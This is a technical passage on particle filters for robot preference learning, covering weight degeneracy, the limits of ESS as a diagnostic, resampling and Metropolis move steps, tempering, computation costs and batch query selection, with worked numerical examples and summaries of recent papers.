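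At 14 bits, 1,000 particles drawn from the prior will probably all miss the region that holds most of the posterior. The ratio $p_n(w)/p_0(w)$ averages 1 over the prior, so a given prior sample has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of a ratio above 4,096. The probability that none of the 1,000 particles exceeds that ratio is at least 76%. If the posterior is roughly Gaussian in four weights, the region where the ratio is below 4,096 holds only about 15% of the posterior. When all the particles lie in that region, normalising their weights gives it 100%. The best particle gets most of the weight only because the others fit the answers even worse.

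The figure of 16,000 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. For the same Gaussian, the log ratio varies by about two bits around its average, which is a factor of four in either direction. The rate of 0.7 bits also can't last, because information gain falls as the posterior narrows.

### The effect of more features

Suppose the particles were drawn from the uniform prior, and the posterior is Gaussian with the same standard deviation in every weight and lies well inside the unit ball. The required number of particles, $2^{\mathrm{KL}}$, then depends on the dimension and the posterior's standard deviation as follows.

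| Features $d$ | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 170 | 2,700 |
| 10 | 18,000 | 18 million |
| 20 | 1.2 million | 1.3 trillion |

Halving the posterior's standard deviation multiplies the required number of samples by $2^d$. If the standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of answers, it halves each time the number of answers quadruples. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) studies the required sample size in a general setting and considers three changes that can make the posterior differ more from the starting distribution: less noise in the observations, a wider prior, and more dimensions. In preference learning, these correspond to a more decisive person, a robot with less initial information, and more features.

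Adding features increases the number of bits needed even if the robot only has to get the overall direction of its weights about right, rather than each of 20 weights to within 0.05. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, prove for error-free answers that the number of bits needed to reach a given average cosine with the true weights grows at least linearly in $d$. The number of particles needed therefore grows at least exponentially in $d$.

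In the simulations, the robot learned between 10 and 30 reward weights and kept 250 particles per feature, so 7,500 for 30 features. If those 7,500 particles start out uniform over the surface of the ball, the best of them typically has a cosine of only about 0.6 with the true weights. Reweighting can't raise the average cosine above that of the best particle, yet the simulated robots reached an average of 0.8 at every dimension tested. The filter almost certainly also moves or replaces particles, a step the paper doesn't describe.

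Most of the paper concerns comparisons chosen by a teacher who already knows the right answer. A robot that picks its own two-option query can expect at most one bit from the answer, but the teacher can pick a comparison that rules out three quarters of the remaining possibilities, which gives two bits. In the simulations, perfectly informed teachers needed about half as many rounds as the robot's own queries did. With plain reweighting, their comparisons would also deplete the particles in about half as many rounds.

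### What ESS misses

ESS is the usual warning sign of degeneracy, and a low value is a reliable one. A high value is much less informative.

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* relates ESS to the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ of the posterior from the starting distribution. With enough particles, ESS is about $M/(1+\chi^2)$, where $M$ is the number of particles. For four features and a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula gives an ESS of about 3 from 1,000 particles. At 0.05 it gives 0.2. But the computed ESS is never less than 1, so once the particle set has collapsed, it stops falling and no longer shows how far the posterior is from the starting distribution.

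More seriously, ESS only compares the particles with each other. If they all predict an answer equally badly, their importance weights stay equal and ESS stays at its maximum. Suppose misleading demonstrations have left every particle close to sample c, which mostly rewards room. The person then answers A, which each particle gave a probability of 0.168. Normalising cancels this common factor, so the software reports the maximum ESS even though none of the particles is a plausible weight vector.

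Chatterjee and Diaconis give an abstract version of this failure. The target distribution puts about half of its probability on one of $N$ values, where $N$ is very large, and the samples are drawn uniformly from all $N$. If far fewer than $N$ samples are drawn, they probably all miss that value and so have equal weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that the estimated variance of an unnormalised average is an unreliable test of convergence. For any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance has probably fallen below the tolerance, whether or not the average is accurate. They suspect, but did not prove, that normalised diagnostics have a similar problem.

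They suggest instead averaging the largest single importance weight over many fresh sets of samples, and trusting the method only if this average is small, say below 0.01. In the running example the largest weight is 0.526 after one answer and 0.708 after two. For reward weights the check takes little compute, since a fresh set of 1,000 prior samples and 20 answers requires 20,000 logistic terms. It is not foolproof, because it also fails on the example with $N$ values.

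### What a collapsed set does to the query scores

A set that has collapsed onto one particle gives every query an information gain of zero, but the scores become too low well before that. The answer to a query can't reveal more than the robot's uncertainty about which particle is the right one, so no estimated gain can exceed the entropy of the importance weights,

$$G(Q)\;\le\;-\sum_m v_m\log_2 v_m.$$

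Raising 2 to the power of this entropy gives an alternative effective sample size, which *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives from the KL divergence. In the running example, this effective sample size is 2.99 after one answer A and 2.08 after two.

If the person answers A to the same query ten times, particle a has 99.4% of the weight and b has nearly all of the rest. The entropy is then 0.054 bits, so no query can have a gain above that. In the query $\psi=(2,2)$, drive A keeps more speed and also leaves more room. Its gain is about 0.00005 bits when computed from the four particles, but 0.17 bits under the exact posterior with a uniform prior on the ball. The exact gain is larger because ten answers about speed against room give almost no information about how much the person cares for the two together.

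If a question is worth asking only when it gains more than 0.1 bits, a robot that stops when it finds no such question will stop here, although one remains. Its estimate will also look very certain, because the particles that still carry significant weight are nearly identical. Other stopping rules can fail in the same way. The handover robot in *Active Perception of Upper-Limb Functional Mobility through Human-Robot Handovers* checks after each handover whether the variance of its estimate is below a threshold. The variance can be low because the robot has learned the answer or because the particle set has collapsed, and these cases can't be distinguished from the variance alone.

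Partial collapse also distorts the choice of questions. When only a and b have any weight, the robot can only learn which of them is right, so the highest-scoring queries are those that separate these two particles, which merely happened to keep their weight. They differ by (0.3, −0.5). With ten features, two remaining particles differ along a single line in a ten-dimensional space, and the robot uses its questions to resolve one arbitrary trade-off.

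Volume removal does not detect when the samples have collapsed to one particle, because a single particle can still predict the even odds that earn the highest score. The robot would keep asking questions, choosing those whose options have equal reward under its one remaining weight vector.

### Systems that reweight particles

Mirenzi and Admoni provide the clearest recent case in robotics. Besides the simulations, they ran a study in which 101 people taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. The reward had nine features, and the robot kept 2,000 particles. Each condition lasted 16 rounds, half taught by the participant and half by a simulated co-teacher. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) also keeps particles over reward weights, but they represent what a human student believes about the robot's reward, and the program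 uses them to choose demonstrations for the student. Merker and colleagues instead use a Metropolis sampler to draw from the posterior given the demonstrations.

Researchers outside robotics also reweight samples. In causal discovery, Bonilla and colleagues used 500 particles and 40 questions to refine a graph of protein signalling, and no more than 1,000 particles in any experiment. In engineering optimisation, *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) uses 2,048 particles to learn how a decision-maker weighs three or five competing objectives. Burnat chose reweighting to avoid the computation that Markov chains require. In each main run, a simulated decision-maker answered about 36 questions. In survey design, *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) reweights the particles after every answer to a questionnaire and leaves them unchanged when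 a respondent skips a question.

The table compares the number of bits that each set of particles is good for with the number of answers it had to handle.

| Setting | Particles | $\log_2M$, bits | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics, simulation, 10 features | 2,500 | 11.3 | 40 |
| Robotics, simulation, 30 features | 7,500 | 12.9 | 80 |
| Robotics, study with people, 9 features | 2,000 | 11.0 | 16 |
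| Causal discovery, protein signalling | 500 | 9.0 | 40 |
| Optimisation, 3 or 5 objectives | 2,048 | 11.0 | about 36 |

Reweighting alone would be enough for the protein study only if its answers gave less than about 0.22 bits of information on average, and choosing questions by information gain is meant to yield more than that. Bonilla and colleagues therefore resample the particles when the effective sample size (ESS) drops too low and then move them with Metropolis steps.

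Neither Burnat nor Fukuda and Inoue describe a move step. Burnat resamples when ESS falls below half the number of particles, while Fukuda and Inoue resample after every answer. Resampling without moves only copies existing particles, so the number of distinct weight vectors cannot increase. This may not matter much with three objectives, because Burnat's weights must sum to one, which leaves two free weights, and 2,048 particles cover that space about as finely as a grid with 45 points per axis. With five objectives there are four free weights, and the equivalent grid has fewer than seven points per axis.

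## Resampling and moving the particles

A program can repair a degenerate particle set by resampling the particles and then moving them. Resampling replaces particles of negligible weight with copies of heavier ones, and the program then moves each copy so that the duplicates separate.

1. Update the importance weights and compute the ESS.
2. If the ESS is at least $M/2$, go straight to the next query.
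3. Otherwise resample: draw $M$ particles from the current set, with probabilities given by the importance weights.
4. Reset every importance weight to $1/M$.
5. Move each particle by one or more Metropolis steps aimed at the posterior given all the answers so far.
6. Go to the next query.

The threshold of one half is a convention. Resampling adds random error, so it isn't worth doing while the weights are fairly even. In the running example, the ESS is 2.56 after the first answer A, which is above the threshold of 2. It falls to 1.76 after the second, which triggers a repair.

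### Copying the survivors

The four importance weights are then 0.708, 0.256, 0.029 and 0.007. The new set should contain copies in proportion to these weights, which means 2.83 of a, 1.02 of b, 0.12 of c and 0.03 of d. The number of copies must be whole, so the software has to round at random, and some ways of rounding add more noise than others.

Multinomial resampling makes four independent draws, while systematic resampling makes only one. It lays the weights end to end, so that a covers the stretch from 0 to 0.708, b up to 0.964, c up to 0.993 and d the rest. It then draws one number $u$ between 0 and 0.25 and picks the particles at $u$, $u+0.25$, $u+0.5$ and $u+0.75$. If $u=0.1$, the four points are 0.1, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.85, which gives three copies of a and one of b.

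| | Multinomial | Systematic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all four copies are a | 25% | 0 |
| Chance that b survives | 69% | 100% |
| Chance that c survives | 11% | 12% |
| Standard deviation of the number of copies of a | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Average number of distinct particles left | 1.82 | 2.14 |

Both methods give each particle the right number of copies on average, but multinomial resampling reduces this set to a single weight vector a quarter of the time.

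Two other methods are also less noisy than multinomial resampling. Stratified resampling draws a separate random number in each quarter of the line. Residual resampling first gives each particle the whole-number part of its share, then fills the remaining places at random. Douc, Cappé and Moulines (2016), in *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering*, prove that neither method adds more variance than multinomial resampling. Systematic resampling has no such guarantee. In their counter-example, the particles alternate between two values. With 1,000 particles, if one value holds 75% of the weight, systematic resampling gives it either all 1,000 places or only 500, with equal probability. Multinomial resampling would give it an average of 750, with a standard deviation of 14. Douc and colleagues think the problem is rare, and shuffling the particles beforehand removes it.

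None of these methods creates a new weight vector. After the reset, the formula gives the maximum ESS of 4, even though the set contains only a and b. Multinomial resampling drops about 368 of 1,000 equally weighted particles, even though equally weighted particles don't need resampling.

The entropy of the importance weights is misleading in the same way. It returns to 2 bits after the reset if each particle is counted separately. Merging the three copies of a into one particle of weight 0.75 gives an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the robot can learn at most that much from the next answer. A program that monitors either number should merge the duplicates first.

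*Bayesian State-Space Modelling on High-Performance Hardware Using LibBi* (2013) points out that resampled copies of fixed parameters stay identical until the software deliberately moves them. This applies to reward weights because they don't change over time.

### Moving the copies

Particle filters that track a changing distribution tend to degenerate progressively. Gilks and Berzuini (2001) proposed resample-move in *Following a moving target* to avoid this. Chopin (2002) developed a special case for parameters that stay fixed while data arrive, as they do in the robot's case.

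The move is the Metropolis step described earlier. From a particle at $w$, the software proposes a nearby $w'$, rejects it if it lies outside the unit ball, and otherwise accepts it with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(w')\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(q_i\mid Q_i,w')}{p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(q_i\mid Q_i,w)}\right\}.$$

The three copies of particle a are all at (0.9, 0.1), where the likelihood of two A answers is $0.832^2=0.692$. Suppose the software proposes a different move for each copy.

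- (0.8, −0.1) has likelihood 0.736, so the software accepts it.
- (0.7, 0.3) has likelihood 0.476, so the software accepts it with probability $0.476/0.692=0.69$.
- (1.0, 0.2) has length 1.02, so the software rejects it and the particle stays at a.

If the second proposal succeeds, three different weight vectors have replaced three identical ones.

These moves need no correction to the importance weights. A Metropolis step satisfies detailed balance, so a particle drawn from the posterior is still a draw from the posterior after the step. A new chain needs burn-in because it starts from an arbitrary point, but resampled particles are already approximate draws from the posterior, so even a single step is valid. If their distribution is somewhat wrong, the steps can only bring it closer to the posterior, though a few steps may not bring it much closer.

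By the same argument, the software could move weighted particles without resampling first. But it would then spend as much computation on particle d, which carries 0.7% of the weight, as on particle a.

#### Why the software must keep every answer

To move particles, the software has to keep every answer, because each move proposes a new vector $w'$ whose fit to the earlier answers it has never calculated. With plain reweighting, it can discard each answer after updating the weights. If a move used only the latest answer, the acceptance probability for (0.7, 0.3) would be $0.690/0.832=0.83$ instead of 0.69. Repeated moves of that kind would spread the particles over the distribution that fits one answer A, and the other answer would have no effect. Storing 150 answers about four features takes only 750 numbers.

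Computing the acceptance probability also requires the prior density, at least up to a constant. A uniform prior on the ball cancels, and a demonstration prior adds its usual term. If the particles came from a Metropolis chain run after the tenth answer, the moves must use the original prior and all the answers, including the first ten.

Moving the particles is harder when the prior exists only as samples. Bonilla and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that it needs only samples from the prior over causal graphs, which is true for reweighting. However, their acceptance ratio contains the prior's density, and their pseudocode describes the computed difference in log posterior as approximate. If the approximation is poor, the moves gradually pull the particles towards the wrong distribution.

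#### What the moves cost

Each step requires computing $n$ logistic terms per particle, if the software stores the likelihood of the current position. With 1,000 particles and 150 answers, five steps per particle require 750,000 terms, which should take a laptop about a tenth of a second.

Repairs also become rarer as answers accumulate. If the posterior over four weights is roughly Gaussian and its variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, the ESS typically halves each time the number of answers grows by about 23%. A robot with a fresh set of particles at answer 20 would need about nine repairs before answer 150, which would require computing about three million logistic terms in total.

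The person need not wait for the particle moves to finish. Watanabe, Choudhury and Hess (2026), in *Online Bayesian Inference for a Dirichlet Process Mixture of Binary Logit Models*, update a model of travellers' choices one trip at a time, and their program can report results from the weighted particles before the moves begin. A robot could likewise use the weighted particles to choose the next query, then run the moves while the person watches the two trajectories.

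### How far to move, and how many times

The particles themselves indicate how large the steps should be. Their weighted mean and covariance are

$$\mu=\sum_m v_m w_m,\qquad \Sigma=\sum_m v_m\,(w_m-\mu)(w_m-\mu)^{\mathsf T},$$

and a random-walk proposal adds Gaussian noise with covariance $(2.4^2/d)\,\Sigma$, the scaling that Haario and colleagues use. The software should compute $\Sigma$ before resampling, because the random rounding only makes the estimate noisier. (Strictly, the posterior stays exactly unchanged only if $\Sigma$ is independent of the particles that the software is moving. The resulting error shrinks as $M$ grows.)

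This works badly if the repair comes too late. After two answers A, the exact posterior in the running example has a standard deviation of about 0.35 along the direction that trades speed against room, and 0.48 along the direction in which both weights rise together. The second is larger because the answers give no information about that direction. The four weighted particles give 0.31 and 0.08. Their covariance mostly reflects the line between a and b, the two survivors, so the proposed moves would be far too small in the direction that still needs exploring. With $d$ features, a set with $d$ or fewer distinct particles has no spread in at least one direction. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix gives the proposals some spread in every direction, but it doesn't recover the missing information.

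Another option is to draw proposals independently of the particle's current position. *Sequential Monte Carlo Squared for online inference in stochastic epidemic models* (2025) uses a Gaussian centred on $\mu$ with covariance $c\Sigma$, where $c$ is a scaling factor. Because the proposal is no longer symmetric, the acceptance ratio needs an additional factor $g(w)/g(w')$, where $g$ is the Gaussian density.

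*Probabilistic Numeric SMC Sampling for Bayesian Nonlinear System Identification in Continuous Time* (2024) recommends proposals that depend only weakly on the old value, because the acceptance rate is then a better measure of how well the moves work. A random walk with tiny steps has a very high acceptance rate but leaves all the copies bunched together, so the set is still degenerate, though this is harder to detect. A Gaussian proposal fits poorly when the posterior is concentrated near the surface of the ball, and many of its samples will fall outside it.

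*Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024), which learns from rankings, makes at least one pass of moves over the particles and continues until more than half of them are distinct or it reaches a limit. If the sampler accepts 32% of proposals, as it does for the uniform prior on the four-dimensional ball, about 15% of the particles will not have moved after five steps. But distinct particles can still be almost identical, so it would be safer to continue until each weight's values before and after the moves are no longer strongly correlated across the particles.

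Watanabe and colleagues measured what the moves contribute. Their choice model is logistic, like the robot's, but each choice may come from any of an unknown number of groups with different coefficients. They simulated 20 data sets of 3,000 choices each and processed them with 1,000 particles. They measured how far the resulting distributions of two coefficients were from those produced by a long Markov chain run on all the data at once. A sweep is one pass over the past choices that redraws each choice's group and then the coefficients.

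| Sweeps per repair | Average distance from the long chain | Total running time, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.466 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.207 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.114 | 57 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 103 |

The first sweep removes more than half of the error, and going from five sweeps to ten removes comparatively little. Even the version with no sweeps redraws the coefficients whenever a new choice arrives, so its particles are never completely fixed. Moving the particles probably helps more for a robot whose particles stay fixed between repairs, though the simpler model may also need fewer moves.

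Raising the ESS threshold from 50% to 80% of $M$ reduced the distance from 0.114 to 0.078 but took 2.7 times as long. Each extra resampling also triggered five more sweeps, so the improvement can't be attributed to resampling alone. Using 5,000 particles instead of 1,000 reduced the distance to 0.065 and took 271 seconds.

The accuracy of predicted choices barely changed across all these settings, so someone who judged the particles only by that accuracy would have concluded that the moves were unnecessary.

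### Jitter and shrinkage

A tempting shortcut is to add a little random noise to each copy and leave out the acceptance test. The software then needs neither the old answers nor the prior density. *Bayesian data assimilation to support informed decision-making in individualised chemotherapy* (2019) describes a step of this kind. After each resampling, it draws new parameters from a normal distribution around the old ones, with a small relative variance. (If the noise is proportional to the parameter, the recipe transfers badly to reward weights, because a weight of zero would never move.)

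Jitter widens the posterior, as the small random steps in a tracking filter do. If the posterior and the jitter both have a standard deviation of 0.05 in some direction, the variance in that direction doubles. Where variance is proportional to $1/n$, with $n$ the number of answers, this is equivalent to discarding half of the answers. Later reweighting can't recover the lost information, because it uses only the new answers.

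Jane Liu and Mike West proposed a correction in 2001. Their kernel first shrinks each particle towards the mean and then adds the noise:

$$w'=a\,w+(1-a)\,\mu+h\,z,\qquad a^2+h^2=1,$$

where $z$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. The mean of the new particles is $a\mu+(1-a)\mu=\mu$, and their covariance is $a^2\Sigma+h^2\Sigma=\Sigma$, so on average both stay the same. A typical setting is $a=0.974$, which makes $h$ about 0.23.

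The kernel still changes the distribution's shape. Each application multiplies the skewness by $a^3$, so ten applications would leave about 45% of it if no answers arrived in between. With enough applications, the kernel turns any distribution into a Gaussian. If the particles started from the uniform prior on the four-dimensional ball, about 20% of them would end up outside it. Discarding those would change the mean and covariance, which the method is designed to preserve. If the particle set had already collapsed, the kernel would preserve a covariance that was too small.

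There is little reason to accept these errors for reward weights, because computing the likelihood of 150 comparisons takes microseconds per particle. The software can use either recipe as a proposal and then apply the Metropolis test. For the shrinkage kernel, the test needs the correction factor $g(w)/g(w')$, where $g$ is the Gaussian density with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Skipping the test makes more sense when computing the likelihood of all past data takes minutes.

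### Introducing a surprising answer in stages

Resampling and moving can fail if a single answer eliminates nearly all the particles, because too few distinct ancestors remain. For equally weighted particles there is a simple bound on how bad this can get. No probability exceeds 1, so the average of $P(q\mid Q,w)^2$ is at most $\bar P(q)$, and therefore

$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{M}=\frac{\bar P(q)^2}{\frac1M\sum_m P(q\mid Q,w_m)^2}\ \ge\ \bar P(q).$$

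An answer with a predicted probability of 0.4 under the particles leaves an ESS of at least 40% of $M$. Well-chosen two-option queries have fairly balanced predictions, so one answer causes a severe loss only if it was very unlikely under the particles. A batch of ten answers can also cause a severe loss, but the software can add the answers one at a time and make repairs in between.

When a single answer is surprising, the software can use tempering to introduce it gradually. It replaces the likelihood $P(q\mid Q,w)$ with $P(q\mid Q,w)^{\varphi}$ and raises $\varphi$ from 0 to 1 in stages. At each stage it picks the largest increase that keeps the ESS above some limit, then reweights, resamples and moves the particles. The moves must use the current $\varphi$ for the new answer and full likelihoods for the old ones.

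Suppose that 40 of 1,000 particles gave the person's answer a probability of 0.9 and the other 960 gave it 0.02. Introducing the answer all at once cuts the ESS to 93. The 40 particles then carry 65% of the weight, so resampling makes about 16 copies of each. If the likelihood is first raised to the power $\varphi=0.53$, the ESS falls to about 500 and resampling makes about six copies of each. The moves spread these copies out before the second stage, which again roughly halves the ESS and makes about three copies of each spread-out particle. The final distribution is the same, but it is represented by many more distinct weight vectors. For logistic answers, the intermediate targets are also log-concave, because raising a likelihood to a positive power only rescales its logarithm.

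Watanabe and colleagues switch tempering on when a new observation would cut the ESS by at least half. They use much smaller stages, each meant to keep about 90% of the effective sample. They left this safeguard on in every run, so their experiments don't show how much it helps.

### Designs from 2026

The documented designs below all come from outside robotics.

| | What the particles represent | Particles | Repair when ESS is below | Moves |
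|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnat | a simulated decision-maker's weights on 3 or 5 benchmark objectives | 2,048 | 50% | none |
| Bonilla and colleagues, protein study | causal graphs | 500 | 50% | 2 Metropolis steps |
| Tiwari and colleagues | an investor's priorities | 200 | 50% | jitter with a Metropolis test |
| Watanabe and colleagues | travellers' choice behaviour | 1,000 | 50% | 5 sweeps |

Burnat's experiments give little evidence that resampling without moves is safe. All the preference-learning methods in the comparison use the same kind of particle set, so we can't tell from the results how much the set itself hurts performance. The lack of moves should hurt most with five objectives, but the only five-objective problem was so easy that even a version that learned no preferences reached nearly zero regret, meaning its recommendation was almost as good as the best possible one. The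 harder problems had three objectives.

Bonilla and colleagues use multinomial resampling, the noisiest of the standard methods, and each of their Metropolis steps adds, removes or reverses one edge of a graph, or changes an edge's weight. The software rejects any proposal that creates a cycle, just as a robot's software rejects weights outside the ball. Two such edits leave a copy very close to its original, so the particles may be distinct but not well spread. The paper's complexity estimate for the moves omits the number of past answers, although the acceptance ratio includes every answer. Checking for cycles probably takes most of the computing time with graphs anyway, but processing the answers would take most of it with linear rewards.

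*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns an investor's priorities through conversation, using pairwise comparisons and other questions. It keeps a permanent log of the answers and replays it whenever it moves the particles. The priority weights can't be negative, so the program jitters their logarithms. A symmetric step in the logarithm is not symmetric in the weight itself, so the acceptance ratio for densities over $w$ needs the extra factor $\prod_j w'_j/w_j$. The paper's description doesn't mention this factor. Without it, the moves would favour small weights and push any that the answers left uncertain towards zero. Robot reward weights can have either sign, so ordinary jitter works without this factor.

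The program measures its uncertainty by the entropy over rankings of the available investments. Particles that produce the same ranking count as one, so duplicates don't inflate this measure, though they do inflate the entropy of the importance weights. In simulated conversations, the full program's average regret fell to 0.038 by the fifth question and then rose to 0.081 by the fifteenth, while a version restricted to pairwise comparisons stayed near 0.027. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the rise to competition between question types. The difference between the versions fits that explanation, since both repair their particles in the same way, but none of the tests removes the particle moves.

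They also protect the particle set by changing which questions the program asks. For each possible answer, they multiply the expected fall in entropy by the square of the fraction of the ESS that would remain. I applied this to the four equally weighted samples of the running example, using the entropy of the importance weights in place of the rankings. The score of the query $\psi=(2,-2)$ falls from 0.289 to 0.148, and that of (5.2, −2.4) falls from 0.634 to 0.218. The second query still wins, but its lead shrinks from 119% to 47% because informative answers concentrate the weights. This may be a sensible precaution with only 200 particles. For a robot with linear rewards it seems like the wrong tradeoff, since extra particles and Metropolis steps take a fraction of a second, while a less informative question uses up the person's patience.

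## Choosing between a new chain, reweighted particles and a Gaussian

After each answer, the person waits while the software updates its samples and picks the next query. To update the samples, the software can run a new Metropolis chain, reweight the existing particles and move them when the effective sample size gets low, or approximate the posterior with a Gaussian, which is easy to sample. With a handful of features and a linear reward, all three updates are fast, and most of the wait comes from scoring the candidate queries. The choice of update matters much more when the reward is a neural network.

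### Where the waiting time goes

A new chain computes the probability of every past answer at every step, which takes steps × $n$ × $d$ multiplications. Reweighting uses only the newest answer and takes $M\times d$. A round of particle moves takes $M\times n\times d$, but it runs only after answers that trigger a repair. To fit a Gaussian, the software can find the posterior's peak in about ten Newton steps, which use the slope and curvature at the current point. This takes roughly $10(nd^2+d^3)$ multiplications, and drawing the samples takes another $Md^2$.

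*Asking Easy Questions*, by Bıyık and colleagues, used 500,000 queries and 100 samples. In an example with the same number of queries and samples, as well as four features and 20 answers so far, a new chain might discard its first 1,000 steps and then keep every 60th point.

| Work after one answer | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Reweighting 100 particles | 400 |
| Fitting a Gaussian and drawing 100 samples | 5,400 |
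| Moving 100 particles five times each | 40,000 |
| New chain of 7,000 steps | 560,000 |
| Scoring 500,000 queries | 200 million |

The new chain needs 1,400 times as many multiplications as reweighting, but switching to reweighting would cut the total number of multiplications by less than 0.3%. The chain would need as many multiplications as the scoring only after about 7,000 answers.

The difference in running time is smaller than this, because scoring is one large matrix product that processors can compute in parallel, while each step of a chain has to wait for the previous one. In Python, a step might have 20 microseconds of overhead even with very few answers, so 7,000 steps would take 0.14 seconds. A graphics card could score the whole pool in a few milliseconds, and the chain would then be slower.

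The simplest way to shorten the wait is to use a smaller pool. A pool of 5,000 random queries has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one from the best 0.1% of all possible queries. Scoring it takes 2 million multiplications, and the new chain then accounts for about a fifth of the total.

Reweighting also saves work in scoring, much more than it saves in the update. The table of answer probabilities depends on the particles and the pool but not on the importance weights, so the software can keep this table, and a second one with the entropy of each entry, until the particles move. Rescoring the pool then takes two weighted sums, with no new exponentials and almost no new logarithms. For 100 particles and 500,000 queries, the two tables take up 400 megabytes, and a laptop can rescore the pool in well under a tenth of a second.

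Every repair makes the tables obsolete. Early on, when a single answer can halve the effective sample size, the software will rebuild them after almost every answer. Between answer 20 and answer 150, the estimated nine repairs would require nine rebuilds, instead of 130 if the software rebuilt the tables after every answer.

A two-option query has only two possible answers, so the program can prepare the next query for each answer while the person watches the trajectories. This doubles the computation but can remove the wait between queries.

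None of these methods helps if the candidate trajectories are slow to produce. Tung and colleagues say that generating trajectory pairs that score well is a major challenge of active preference learning. Their system searches over the robot's surroundings as well as its reward weights, so it can't rely on a fixed pool of trajectories for a single scene.

### Starting the new chain from the old samples

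A new chain needs only a short burn-in if it starts from a sample of the previous posterior. (Papers on preference learning also say "warm start" when they mean a prior built from demonstrations, which is a different idea.)

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* tests several methods, including one that runs a Markov chain over the last layer of a neural network. The first run takes 500 warm-up steps and 500 further steps. After each new answer, the chain runs for only 20 warm-up steps and another 500 steps, a total of 520 instead of 1,000.

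The software can reduce the work further by starting 100 short chains, one from each old sample, and keeping only their end points. The old samples are already spread over the old posterior and nearly independent, so no chain has to cross the whole posterior to provide variety. If each chain makes 60 steps, the total is 6,000, close to the single chain's 7,000. But the 100 chains can run in parallel, so the person waits for 60 rounds of computation instead of 7,000.

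If the chains are too short, their end points still partly follow the old posterior. Reweighting and resampling the old samples before running the chains corrects this, and turns the method into resample-move with a repair after every answer. This is probably the best default for a linear reward with few features, because 40,000 multiplications take almost no time and the software doesn't need to check whether the particles need repair.

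### Asking several queries per update

When each update took a minute, researchers asked several questions per update. In batch querying, the software draws one set of samples, scores the pool once, and picks $b$ queries to ask in a row.

The drawback is redundancy, because the software chooses the later queries in a batch without knowing the earlier answers. With the four samples of the running example, the query (5.2, −2.4) has an information gain of 0.634 bits, so a program that takes the highest scores would fill the batch with near copies of it. But a second copy adds only 0.236 bits on average. A query with $\psi=(5.5, 1.5)$ scores 0.474 bits on its own, yet it adds 0.247 bits after the first query, slightly more than the copy does. The difference is small here because queries can't vary much with only two features. With ten features, a batch of near copies would give little information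 about most of the reward weights.

Finding the best batch exactly is infeasible because there are about $2.25\times10^{16}$ ways to choose 10 queries from a shortlist of 200. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore used heuristics. Their greedy method takes the queries with the highest scores and ignores similarity. The other methods measure similarity by the distance between feature differences. The medoid method groups the shortlist into $b$ clusters and takes the most central query from each, and a variant applies the same steps only to queries on the shortlist's outer boundary. Successive elimination repeatedly finds the two closest queries and drops the one with the lower score until $b$ remain.

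The 2024 sequel by Biyik and colleagues added a method based on determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions that favour varied sets. The program builds a matrix whose entry for queries $i$ and $j$ is the product of their scores and their similarity,

$$L_{ij}=g_i\,g_j\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\psi_i-\psi_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $g_i$ is the information gain of query $i$ and $\sigma$ sets how close two queries must be to count as similar. It then adds queries one at a time so that the determinant of the batch's part of the matrix is as large as possible. For two queries the determinant is $g_i^2g_j^2(1-S_{ij}^2)$, where $S_{ij}$ is the exponential term, so two identical queries score zero however informative each one is.

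All of these distances treat $\psi$ and $-\psi$ as different queries, although swapping trajectories A and B flips the sign of $\psi$ without changing the question. For example, they place (5.2, −2.4) and (−5.2, 2.4) far apart. Taking the smaller of the distances to $\psi_j$ and $-\psi_j$ would fix this.

A program could also measure redundancy directly. With 1,000 samples and a shortlist of 200, it can build a batch of ten by repeatedly adding the query that most increases the batch's total information. This requires tracking all 1,024 possible patterns of answers, which takes about 200 million multiplications, fewer than scoring the original pool. The information from a fixed set of queries is submodular, so the resulting batch would have at least 63% of the information in the best one, apart from sampling error.

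The 2024 paper kept the 2018 batch size of ten, sample count of 1,000 and pool size, but scored queries by information gain instead of volume removal. These were the average times per query, in seconds.

| Task | 2018, one at a time | 2018, successive elimination | 2024, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 | 5.5 | 36.4 |
| Tossing | 149.3 | 3.9 | 46.2 |
| Lunar lander | 177.4 | 4.1 | 69.4 |
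| Swimmer | 188.9 | 4.1 | 146.3 |

In 2024, the batch methods took about 3 to 4 seconds per query, so a person would wait about half a minute for ten queries and then answer them without interruption.

These times overstate the advantage of batches. The one-at-a-time method searched continuously for new trajectories, while the batch methods used the pool. Sampling and scoring take as long for one query as for ten, so a one-at-a-time method with the pool would have needed roughly 30 seconds per query. That is close to the 36 seconds measured for driving, so nearly all of the speed-up there came from sharing the work among ten queries. For the swimmer, most of it came from avoiding the continuous search.

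Biyik and colleagues argue that querying one at a time from the pool would still be slow because of the adaptive Metropolis sampler. But the scoring seems to have required more computation than the sampler, since it involved 500 million answer probabilities, compared with 3.6 million for a chain of 60,000 steps with 60 answers. The sampler could still have been the bottleneck if it ran in slow interpreted code.

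It is harder to tell how much redundancy within a batch slows learning in practice. In the 2018 paper's artificial linear system, where the simulated person made mistakes, asking one query at a time produced the most learning per query. Among the batch methods, successive elimination did best on average and greedy selection did worst. In the lunar lander and tossing tasks, the one-at-a-time method did poorly because its continuous search failed, so those results don't show how much batching reduces learning per query.

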